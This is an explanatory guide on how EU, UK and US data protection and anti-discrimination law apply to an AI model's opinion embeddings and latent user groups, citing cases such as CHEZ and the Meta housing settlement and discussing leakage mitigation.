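In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two "omnibus" laws, each of which would amend several digital laws. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed on the AI omnibus on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The law has been in force since 27 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It adds Article 4a to the AI Act and extends the exception to companies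 that provide or use any other AI system or model. They may process special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 4a doesn't require them to test for such biases.

The conditions have practical consequences for the tests described earlier:

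| Condition in Article 4a | What it means for the example company |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Try public surveys and test accounts before using real users' race |
| Technical limits on reuse, and strong security such as pseudonymisation | Keep race labels in a separate store that the assistant can't read |
| Strict, documented control of access | Give access only to named people who have a duty of confidentiality |
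| No access for other parties | Run the probe inside the company |
| Deletion once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is first | Expect to collect new labels for later tests |
| A written record of why the processing was strictly necessary | Explain why the surveys or test accounts were not enough |

The ban on access by other parties complicates independent assessment. An outside assessor could write the test code, have the company's staff run it, and receive only the aggregate results. It is less clear whether a contractor who acts only on the company's instructions counts as another party, so the company should settle this before sharing any labels.

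Article 4a also fits some tests better than others. Comparing the answers that two racial groups receive is clearly a search for bias. A probe measures only leakage, but the company can argue that measuring leakage is part of that search, because the amount of leakage limits how large a gap in answers the embedding could cause. The argument is stronger if tests with matched accounts have already shown that the assistant answers the latent groups differently. Those accounts belong to invented users, so this first step needs no data on anyone's race.

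Asking volunteers for explicit consent avoids many of these problems, because the company can then rely on Article 9(2)(a) instead. It would still need to protect the labels and use them only for the test. Article 9 also covers estimates of race from names, since they are themselves data on race. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on race and religion to monitor equality of treatment. This permission does not cover data on political opinions or the use of data to make decisions about particular people.

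### Changes to the GDPR that are still proposals

The second omnibus would amend the GDPR itself, but it was not yet law in December 2026. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still had to agree a final text with the Parliament.

The most relevant proposal is a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for developing and operating AI systems and models. Companies often train models on huge collections of internet text, which inevitably include information about some people's politics, religion and health. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that such training conflicts with the general prohibition on processing special category data. Under the Commission's proposal, a company would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any that it found. If removal required disproportionate effort, the company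 would have to prevent the data from influencing the model's outputs or reaching third parties.

That exception would be little help to the example assistant. It covers sensitive data that remain in a system despite the company's efforts to keep them out, but the assistant collects political opinions on purpose. The assistant is also meant to let those opinions influence its answers, which the Commission's conditions would prevent.

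Latvia objected to the proposal in comments collected by the Council of the EU, arguing that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), accuses the member states of "creating massive loopholes for AI". Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reports that the member states' position would open up personal data for AI training at the expense of privacy.

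Other changes that would have affected opinion embeddings have lost support. A leaked draft from November 2025 would have limited Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive trait directly, which would have reversed much of *OT*, but the Commission dropped this before publishing its proposal. The Commission did propose a narrower definition of personal data, but the digital rights network EDRi found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council text had removed it, along with the changes to the structure of Article 22. White confirms in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's final position keeps the existing definition. A company designing an assistant now should follow the current GDPR rather than plan around an exception that may change or never pass.

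### How four US states differ

Privacy laws in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Maryland give extra protection to data revealing race or religious beliefs, but none of them lists political opinions. Ana's stance on gun laws is enough to bring the example assistant under Article 9 in Europe, but under these state laws it is sensitive only if it helps to reveal something they do list, such as her religion.

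| State | Rule for data on race or religion | Treatment of inferences |
|---|---|---|
| California | Users can tell a business to limit its use of the data | The right applies only if the business uses the data to infer characteristics |
| Colorado | The company needs consent | State rules cover inferences that a company uses to indicate race or religion |
| Connecticut | The company needs consent | Since July 2026, people can also access inferences about themselves |
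| Maryland | The company may process the data only if this is strictly necessary for a product or service the user requested, and may not sell them | The law covers data "revealing" these traits |

California also counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them internally. Chloe could therefore ask to see her 0.69 in California, although the state doesn't classify it as sensitive data.

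Colorado's rules are the most specific about inference. In one of their examples, location data become sensitive if a company uses them to infer that someone visited a mosque and is therefore a Muslim. A company can draw such an inference about an adult without consent only if the purpose is obvious to a reasonable person, the company deletes the inference within 24 hours, and it does not share the inference or use it for anything else. The example assistant keeps embeddings in its backups for a year, so it could not use this exemption.

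The Colorado definition depends on what the company uses an inference for. It would probably not cover an embedding from which someone could recover race if nobody has used it for that. The CJEU would not treat the company's purpose as decisive. Maryland's law is broader than Colorado's on this point because it refers to data revealing the trait. Consent also can't replace Maryland's requirement of strict necessity, so Chloe's agreement to a religious profile would not be enough there unless the service she had requested depended on it.

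Whether a law applies can also depend on how many users the assistant has. An assistant with 1,000 users would be too small for the Colorado and Maryland laws, but since July 2026 Connecticut's law has applied to almost any business that processes sensitive data there. The GDPR has no minimum number of users.

### What this means for Chloe's records

Under the GDPR, the assessor can now go back to the inventory and decide what the company must do with each record:

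| Record | Special category data? | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log and saved notes | Yes, where Chloe discusses politics, religion or her health | Leave these subjects out of the notes unless she has agreed |
| 19 stated opinions | Yes, for the political and religious ones | Get explicit consent and let her see and delete them |
| The prediction of 0.69 | Yes, because it is a predicted political opinion | Get separate consent, label it as a guess and let her correct it |
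| Embedding, including backups | Yes for politics; unclear for race | Delete it everywhere if she withdraws consent |
| Latent group number | Probably, because it helps predict her politics | Keep it away from advertisers and lenders |
| Monthly marketing report | No, if it contains only totals for large groups | Check that no total exposes an individual |
| Activations | Yes, while they contain her views | Discard them when the answer is complete |

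The latent group number is less clearly sensitive than the stated opinions, because a number from 1 to 6 could in principle reflect only taste in films. In the study by Li and colleagues, however, people's clusters predicted their answers about as well as their party did. The company can settle the question by testing whether group numbers predict its own users' political stances.

If the company has many users, it will also need a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before large-scale processing of special category data. The inventory and test results would supply much of the evidence.

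A company that doesn't want to ask for consent could drop the political and religious questions and refit the embedding on views about films, novels and travel. It would then hold no stated sensitive opinions, so whether Article 9 applied would depend on the leakage test. The company could reasonably treat the new embedding as ordinary personal data if competent probes could no longer recover race, religion or political opinions from it. But if probes could still identify members of a small religious minority with near certainty, the company would need consent, even though none of the remaining questions mentioned religion.

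## Decide whether anti-discrimination law applies

Anti-discrimination law could make the example assistant's credit card suggestions and job leads unlawful, but it will rarely affect the tone of an answer or the choice of news stories. It restricts how the company may treat Chloe because of certain traits, and only in certain activities. Limits on what the company may record about her come from data protection law.

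An assessor can work through five questions in order:

1. Does the law cover the activity, such as hiring, lending, housing or the supply of goods and services?
2. Does it protect the trait in that activity?
3. Who is responsible: the company that runs the assistant, or a lender, employer or landlord who uses it?
4. Does someone treat people worse because of the trait (direct discrimination), or does a neutral rule put a protected group at a disadvantage (indirect discrimination)?
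5. Can whoever is responsible justify the difference?

A "no" to either of the first two ends the inquiry, however large the difference between groups. For race and religion, the main laws cover the following:

| Activity | US federal law | EU directives | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Race and religion | Race and religion or belief | Race and religion or belief |
| Credit | Race and religion | Race | Race and religion or belief |
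| Housing | Race and religion | Race | Race and religion or belief |
| Other goods and services | Race in contracts; race and religion in hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment | Race | Race and religion or belief |

The United States has a separate statute for each of the first three activities in the table: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for jobs, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) for credit, and the Fair Housing Act for housing. The EU's Race Equality Directive covers all four activities, but its Employment Equality Directive, which protects religion or belief, covers only work and training. National laws can go further. Irish law, for example, forbids shops and banks from treating customers worse because of their religion. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers everything in the table.

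None of these laws lists political opinion. In the United States, protection against discrimination by private companies depends on state and local law. Washington, DC, protects political affiliation in jobs, housing and services, but defines it as belonging to or endorsing a party, so a view on gun laws would not count. Seattle protects political ideology, which is broader. California limits employers' control over their employees' politics but has no similar rule protecting customers. Northern Ireland, where the Equality Act mostly doesn't apply, protects political opinion in jobs and services.

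### When a conversation becomes a regulated activity

If the assistant explains photosynthesis more patiently to one latent group than to another, no US statute on jobs, credit or housing applies. The nearest federal law is Section 1981, which gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, including subscriptions to an assistant. But it covers only intentional discrimination, and claimants must show that they would have been treated better but for their race. State law can be broader. California's Unruh Act applies to businesses of every kind, and in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023) a California appeal court let a woman sue over insurance advertisements that Facebook's tools had allegedly kept from women and older people.

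In Britain, the Equality Act may well cover every conversation with an assistant that anyone can use, because the assistant is a service to the public even if it is free. The Race Equality Directive has a similar effect in the EU. Most chat is still lawful in Britain because a claimant has to show worse treatment or a disadvantage, and a user who sees a choral service third in a list instead of eighth has suffered neither.

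An answer gets closer to the regulated activities as the assistant does more of the choosing. Explaining how interest works is general information. Naming three cards and linking to the application forms is closer to what a broker does, and the US rules under ECOA treat anyone who regularly refers applicants to lenders as a creditor for the purpose of the ban on discrimination. Title VII likewise covers employment agencies, which it defines as anyone who regularly undertakes to find workers for employers or jobs for workers, even without payment. An assistant that recommends neighbourhoods according to a user's inferred race is doing what the Fair Housing Act forbids estate agents to do. (The field study of chatbot recommendations detected no such difference by race.)

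Ranking people instead of products creates a more direct risk. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, which supplies screening software. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to its software. A supplier can therefore share responsibility with the employer that uses its system.

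When an assistant acts for a user, responsibility depends partly on what the user is doing. If Ana is letting a flat and tells her assistant to shortlist the applicants, she has a landlord's duties and can't avoid them by delegating the choice. If Chloe's assistant picks a plumber for her, British law on services doesn't restrict her choice, because it binds the service provider, not the customer. It would still bind the company that supplies the assistant.

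### Direct and indirect discrimination

Whether discrimination is direct or indirect affects what a claimant has to prove and whether the company can defend itself. In Britain, a company has almost no defence to direct race discrimination. To prove indirect discrimination, a claimant must show that the company applied a rule to everyone, that the rule put people of the claimant's race at a particular disadvantage, and that the claimant suffered that disadvantage. The company can still win by showing that the rule was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law is similar.

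American disparate-impact cases usually have three steps. The claimant shows that a practice causes a difference between groups, the company shows that it needs the practice, and the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less harm.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that a test caused the disadvantage, but not why it did. Civil servants had to pass the test to become eligible for promotion, and ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody knew. The ruling helps anyone challenging the use of an embedding, because its coordinates have no labels and its effects may be just as hard to explain.

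*CHEZ* (C-83/14), which the CJEU decided in 2015, is the most useful European case for latent groups. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa mounted its meters six or seven metres up on pylons in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering. Elsewhere, it mounted them no higher than 1.7 metres. The complainant, Ms Nikolova, was a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma and could not read her meter.

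The Court held that she could rely on the Race Equality Directive because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. The practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents, even though others lived there. The Court left that question to the Bulgarian tribunal but pointed to warning signs. The company had said that mainly Roma people tampered with meters, it applied the practice to the whole district regardless of individual behaviour, and it had not supplied evidence of the tampering. Even if the discrimination was only indirect, the company would have to show that no less offensive method would work.

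A latent group, like the district, has mixed membership. A claim of direct discrimination against the company can succeed even if some members of the group are White. But showing that most members are of one race doesn't prove the claim, because it also depends on why the company treated the group as it did.

*Jyske Finans* (2017) limits this argument. A Danish lender demanded extra identification from a car loan applicant because he was born in Bosnia. The CJEU held that country of birth alone does not establish someone's ethnic origin and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. A single opinion is usually even weaker evidence of ethnicity than a birthplace. A claimant with a leakage test and data on the assistant's answers broken down by race would have much better evidence than the loan applicant had.

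### Perception and association

A company can discriminate against someone for a trait they don't have. If the assistant infers that Ben is Catholic and withholds a job lead for that reason, British law protects him even if he is an atheist. American law similarly focuses on the employer's motive. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable for rejecting an applicant to avoid accommodating her headscarf, even if it only suspected that she wore it for religious reasons.

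Discrimination by association occurs when someone is disadvantaged because of another person's protected trait. In *Coleman* (2008), the CJEU held that EU law protected a woman whose employer allegedly treated her worse because her son was disabled. *CHEZ* extended protection to people who suffer alongside a protected group without belonging to it. Since January 2024, the Equality Act has expressly allowed indirect discrimination claims by people outside the protected group who suffer substantially the same disadvantage.

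### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

British courts look for an exact correspondence between the proxy and the protected trait, or for evidence that the trait was the reason for the treatment. No court has set a level of balanced accuracy above which a proxy counts as the trait itself.

*James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) shows what exact correspondence means. The council gave free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, got in free. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that the policy was direct sex discrimination because state pension age itself differed by sex.

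Opinions rarely come close to being equivalent to a protected attribute. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a bakery in Northern Ireland refused to make a cake with the message "Support Gay Marriage". The UK Supreme Court found no discrimination because of sexual orientation, partly because people of every orientation support gay marriage. By the same reasoning, a view on policing is not equivalent to race. A stated belief in a particular god is different, because it is itself information about the person's religion.

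Courts treat worse treatment because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. A claimant could compare this to the earlier example of a small cluster that contained only members of group B. The company could reply that the cluster's makeup is an accident of who its current users are, and that someone of another race could join the cluster tomorrow. It is unclear which argument would win.

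American law puts more weight on purpose. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, concerned a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for government jobs when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The US Supreme Court upheld the law because the state had passed it despite its effect on women, not because of that effect. The Court drew a related distinction in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), where it ruled that an employer that fires someone to avoid paying a pension is not necessarily acting because of age, even though pensions and age are related. The employer might be acting because of age if it used pension status to pick out older workers.

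A company's purpose can change once it has tested its system. Suppose it learns that groups 1 and 2 contain a disproportionate share of a racial minority and keeps using them because they predict who clicks on an advertisement. That knowledge alone may not prove disparate treatment in the United States. An email suggesting that the company keep the groups because they are "a good way to reach White customers" would be much stronger evidence.

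### When a political view becomes a protected belief

Britain's Equality Act protects philosophical beliefs as well as religions, so it covers some political views. *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), which concerned a man's belief that climate change imposes moral duties, set out the usual test. The person must genuinely hold the belief. The belief must be more than an opinion based on the information currently available, concern a weighty aspect of human life, be serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society.

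In *Forstater* (2021), an appeal tribunal held that the last condition excludes only extreme beliefs, such as Nazism. The claimant's belief that sex is biological and immutable therefore met it. Tribunals have also protected ethical veganism.

Ana's 0.75 on "stricter gun laws" would probably fail this test because it shows an opinion on a policy but no wider belief. But 20 stances together might reveal a belief such as pacifism or democratic socialism, and a company that withheld job leads because of it could face a claim of direct discrimination. The result would depend on the person's actual or perceived belief, whether or not the assistant had a name for it. The CJEU, by contrast, has distinguished religious and philosophical beliefs from political opinions, which the EU employment directive doesn't protect.

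### Disparate impact in the United States in December 2026

An opinion embedding can contain a racial pattern that nobody intended, so disparate impact is often the most natural American claim. It has also become harder to use. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules, guidance and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. The order binds federal agencies, but it can't repeal a statute or prevent private lawsuits. The position therefore differs from one activity to another:

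| Area | Federal agencies | Can private claimants still sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Have largely stopped pursuing it | Yes, under Title VII itself |
| Housing | Have proposed to remove the rule | Yes, under Supreme Court precedent |
| Credit | Have removed it by a final rule | Uncertain |
| Federally funded programmes | Several have removed it by final rules | No, since a 2001 Supreme Court decision |

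Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so only Congress or the courts can remove it. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the statute, told its staff to close open disparate-impact cases, but workers can still take such claims to court.

For housing, Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that disparate-impact claims are allowed, but required a strong causal connection between the policy and the disparity. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its disparate-impact rule and leaving the issue to the courts. The removal was still a proposal in August, when HUD (2026) published a further notice with comments open until October.

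Credit law has changed most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule on 22 April 2026, in force since 21 July, which states that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, focusing it on statements of an intention to discriminate. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intent.

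Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* stresses that courts may still read ECOA differently. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Mortgage lenders can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act, so Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects in other lending, including credit cards.

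Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers federally funded programmes. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar repeal in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported one by the Education Department in July. These changes would matter to the example company only if it received federal funding, perhaps for an assistant that schools use.

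HUD argues in its August notice that liability for unintended differences pushes organisations to measure results by race and then adjust them by race, which could itself be unlawful. This concern is somewhat persuasive if a company would even out credit card suggestions by giving each race a quota. It is much weaker if the company can close the gap by using income and debts instead of opinions, since that treats nobody differently because of race. The National Consumer Law Center objects that the credit rule abandons 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

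Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in areas including housing, lending and employment, according to the fair housing organisation NFHA (2026). A company that followed only the federal agencies could still face a state investigation.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in high-risk systems. On 14 May 2026, less than two months before its start date, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Byte Back (2026) describes as far narrower. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on the state's existing anti-discrimination law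 instead (DLA Piper, 2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the repeal also removed the requirement for companies that use high-risk systems to run risk management programmes. Discrimination by a company can still be unlawful in Colorado, but the company won't have a general duty under the AI law to look for it in advance.

### The Meta housing settlement

The closest precedent for latent groups is the US government's case against Meta over housing advertisements on Facebook. Civil rights groups sued the company in 2018, and it settled in March 2019 by agreeing to remove some targeting options for housing, job and credit advertisements. The Department of Housing and Urban Development then brought its own charge. On 21 June 2022, the Justice Department filed both a lawsuit and a proposed settlement.

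The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) challenged three parts of Facebook's advertising system. Advertisers had been able to include or exclude people by categories such as "African American (US)" multicultural affinity or an interest in Islam. A tool called Lookalike Audience found people who resembled an advertiser's customers. Facebook's algorithms then selected which eligible people saw each advertisement.

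Lookalike Audience worked much like a search for neighbours in an embedding. An advertiser might supply a list of its 100 best customers, and an algorithm would find many more users with similar characteristics. No one had to specify a race or sex, but if the customers were mostly men, the algorithm could learn to find men.

After the 2019 settlement, Facebook made a version of the tool for housing, credit and job advertisements, called Special Ad Audience. It said this version did not consider age, gender, religious views, political views or zip code, among other things. The change had little effect on the audience's sex ratio. When testers supplied a list of only men, the old tool delivered the advertisement to an audience that was 99% male, and the new tool to one that was more than 95% male. The complaint alleged that protected traits remained "encoded within" the other data, and that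 Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing the traits would not be enough.

*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) found a similar pattern for race. A lookalike audience built from a list of Black people contained 61% of the people on a much larger list of Black people, but only 16% of those on a comparable list of White people. Among people on the two large lists, audience membership alone therefore predicted race with a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. Special Ad Audience produced a slightly smaller skew. The researchers could check race only for people in North Carolina, who were probably a minority of each audience, so they called the overall result suggestive.

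The government also tested how Facebook delivered ads after an advertiser had chosen an audience. It placed more than 150 ads for homes in two adjacent towns near New York City, one more than 60% African American and the other more than 90% White. The eligible audience contained equal numbers of Black and White people, similar in income, age and sex. Across more than 80,000 deliveries, Facebook's algorithms disproportionately showed White users homes in the mostly White town and Black users homes in the mostly Black town. Further tests indicated that users' expressed interest in either town did not cause this difference.

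The lawsuit alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. For disparate treatment, the government relied partly on Facebook's decision to give its algorithms data that encoded protected traits, without technical measures to stop the algorithms from using them. This theory would make intent much easier to prove than a rule that requires someone to have wanted a racial difference. For disparate impact, the government argued that Facebook could show relevant advertisements by less discriminatory means.

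Meta denied wrongdoing, and the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) contains no finding of liability. The company paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and stopped using Special Ad Audience for housing. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who see it and adjusts delivery to make the two groups more similar.

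The system weights each eligible person by the number of advertisements of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days, so that differences in how much time groups spend on Facebook don't count as discrimination. Meta uses the sex people state in their profiles, estimates race with a privacy-enhanced version of BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses, and works with totals rather than individual labels.

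The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023. They covered the vast majority of housing advertisements. By the end of that year, the variance had to be at most 10% in 91.7% of those advertisements for sex and in 81.0% for estimated race. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked compliance, and court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026.

A 10% limit can permit a large shortfall for one group. Suppose the eligible audience, after weighting, is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic and 60% White, while the actual audience is 12%, 18% and 70%. The total variation distance is half of 8 + 2 + 10, or 10 percentage points, so by that measure the advertisement would just meet the limit. Yet the Black share of the actual audience would be 40% lower than the Black share of the eligible audience. (The parties tracked the system's development with the earth mover's distance, which gives the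 same result if moving people between any two groups counts equally.) An assessor who sets a similar target should also check each group separately.

For the example company, the case is more a warning than a binding rule, because no judge decided whether encoded traits are enough for disparate treatment and the settlement covers only housing. Federal agencies today would be unlikely to bring the disparate-impact half of the case. But similar evidence could support private claims, and given this history, a company would find it hard to plead ignorance that similarity groups can reproduce race or sex after it removes the labels.

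### Wachter's argument on affinity profiling

Wachter argues that people in Europe should be able to claim discrimination by association if a company treats them worse because it associates them with a protected group, whether or not they belong to it. On this view, Facebook's distinction between affinity for an ethnic group and membership of it should not defeat a claim.

She sees two practical advantages. People could challenge a company without disclosing their religion or sexual orientation in court. People the company had misclassified could also bring claims, and could act together with actual members of the group. In the example assistant, a White user in latent group 1 could object to losing the same credit card suggestions as the group's Black users.

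*CHEZ* supports much of this, since Ms Nikolova could bring a claim although she wasn't Roma. But she lived and worked among the people the company allegedly had in mind. A user in a latent group usually hasn't met the other members and doesn't know the group exists. A court might accept that the group number creates an equivalent connection, but that would extend the case law.

Equating interest with association is also risky. If liking a Black musician is enough to associate someone with Black people, the law could repeat the stereotype it is meant to challenge. Almost every taste is more common in some protected group, so applying the argument too broadly would make ordinary recommendations suspect. A sensible limit is to require evidence that the company acted because of the link with the protected group, or that its rule put that group at a disadvantage. Indirect discrimination law already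 covers the second case, and it doesn't require a court to decide what an interest means.

Wachter's argument also cannot extend the law to new activities. The EU directives don't prohibit religious discrimination in the supply of goods and services, so unless national law does, neither a Muslim user nor someone the company wrongly associates with Islam is protected there. Her argument makes more people eligible to claim, but she recognises that people seldom learn which advertisements or offers they did not see. They would still need evidence from test accounts, regulators or the company itself.

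### Tone, news, credit cards and job leads

The law most likely to apply depends on how the assistant uses the latent group number:

| Use | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Section 1981, only for intentional racial discrimination | Race Equality Directive | Equality Act, as a service |
| News selection | Usually none | Race Equality Directive, in principle | Equality Act, unless the media exemption applies |
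| Credit card suggestions | ECOA and state law | Race Equality Directive | Equality Act, as a service |
| Job leads | Title VII and state law | Both equality directives | Equality Act, as an employment service |

The company can keep differences in tone if they are only a matter of style. More formal answers for one group are not worse treatment if they are equally accurate, useful and polite. They are worse treatment if the assistant patronises users it associates with a racial minority, uses a stereotyped dialect with them or explains less. To check, an assessor would need blind ratings of answers given to matched accounts. In Britain and the EU, a consistent pattern of worse answers for one race could support a claim. In the United States, the claimant would also need evidence that race was the reason.

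Putting a news story about gun laws first for users who follow the subject is very unlikely to be unlawful. US federal law has no general rule against it, and the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing which posts appear in a feed can be protected speech. In Britain, the Equality Act's rules on services exempt the provision of online content to protect editorial freedom, though it is unclear whether a personalised answer from an assistant qualifies. The Race Equality Directive has no express exemption for media content, but showing stories in a different order is a weak basis for a claim.

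The assessor should check whether one group loses important information, such as a change in housing benefits or a product warning. Any job or housing advertisements in the news summary need a separate assessment, because placing them between articles doesn't make them news.

**Credit card suggestions.** The company should stop using the group number here. In the earlier credit card calculation, members of racial group B saw the standard card a quarter as often as members of group A. That would be strong evidence of indirect discrimination in Britain, and of indirect racial discrimination in the EU. Showing people cards they are likely to want is a legitimate aim, but the group number is hard to justify when financial information would serve it better.

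A court might decide that the 3-point gap in the earlier example with six latent groups is too small to count as a particular disadvantage, especially if the users could easily find the card elsewhere.

Under US federal law, the claim is weak without evidence of intent. The company may count as a creditor if it regularly refers users to lenders. But a user who never learns about a card has not applied for it, and leaving the card out of an answer is not a statement that would discourage them from applying. The CFPB no longer recognises disparate impact, and a private claimant relying on it would have to persuade a court that the bureau is wrong. State law may be more favourable to the claimant. The claim would be much stronger if the assistant submitted applications for users or rejected applications on a lender's behalf.

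The assessor needs the share of suitable users of each race who see the card, the company's reasons for using the group number, and a test of whether financial information works as well as the group number. Take-up figures by race would show whether the group number is useful only because it tracks race. Internal messages could show whether anyone at the company knew this and intended it.

Job leads are the clearest case for not using the group number, because Title VII, both EU directives and the Equality Act cover employment. An assistant that regularly finds vacancies for users could count as an employment agency in the United States, and in Britain the Equality Act expressly covers services for finding people work. An employer that pays for its vacancies to appear and sets the criteria may also be responsible.

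Suppose the assistant shows senior vacancies to 30% of users in groups 1 and 2, and to 60% of users in the other four groups. Groups 1 and 2 contain 55% of the minority and 25% of other users, so 43.5% of the minority and 52.5% of other users see the vacancies. The minority's rate is 83% of the rate for other users. If the assistant showed the vacancies to only 20% of users in groups 1 and 2, the rates would be 38% and 50%, and the ratio would fall to 76%.

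Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate in hiring is a sign of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. A smaller difference can still be evidence if it is statistically and practically significant. British and EU courts have no fixed threshold. The comparison should cover only users who are looking for work and have the required qualifications, since including everyone else could hide a gap or create one.

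The company would also have to justify using opinions to choose which vacancies people see. Skills, experience, location and stated preferences are usually more relevant, and a user who wants to work for a church or a political party can say so. To assess a claim, the company needs logs of the vacancies available for each request, which users saw them and which inputs affected the choice. Comparing matched accounts can show whether the group number caused the difference. If the logs show that the assistant withheld vacancies because it inferred a religion, a British claimant could have a direct discrimination case without group statistics, even if the inference was wrong.

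## Reduce leakage or restrict how the representation is used

A company can collect fewer opinions, remove the attribute from the embedding, limit which functions read the embedding, or give users control over it. The first two reduce leakage, while limiting which functions read the embedding can prevent harmful use even if it still leaks. For the example assistant, limits on use matter most, because removing political information from an embedding of political opinions would leave little useful information.

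### Collect fewer opinions

If a company stores fewer opinions, less data can be stolen or misused. A few answers may be enough for personalisation, since VISTA needed only about 8 per person on average. A team can measure how much each question improves the system's responses and how much it adds to leakage, then drop the questions that mostly add leakage.

Answers to the remaining questions may still reveal the attribute. In the earlier invented results, dropping four questions on policing and guns lowered a probe's balanced accuracy for race only from 75% to 67%. Dropping a question also doesn't stop users from raising the subject, and the assistant may then save a note about it.

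Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites messages before the assistant sees them. For example, it would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that more than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied sensitive information to the user. However, the assistant then doesn't know that the user is trying to quit, so it can't tailor its advice.

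### Adversarial training

If the team wants to keep all 20 questions, it can try to remove race while fitting the embedding. Adversarial training uses three networks. An encoder turns the input into a representation, a second network uses the representation for the main task, and an adversary tries to predict the protected attribute from it. The adversary learns to predict better, while the encoder learns to make

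task error − λ × adversary's error

as small as possible. A larger λ puts more weight on defeating the adversary. If training works, the adversary ends up guessing.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that this result can be misleading. They trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets and tested whether a classifier could recover race from its representation, using race labels that a program had inferred from users' locations and words. Without adversarial training, the classifier was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data, it scored 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier reached 59.7%.

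The encoder had learned to defeat one adversary, but it wouldn't necessarily defeat every classifier. Using five adversaries at once reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could no longer learn the main task.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) found that some of the original leakage was specific to the sample. Classifiers that had recovered gender and age in the original tweets mostly scored within 3 percentage points of guessing on text from other sources. This was true even without adversarial training, so there may have been little general information about gender and age to remove. The paper did not retest race.

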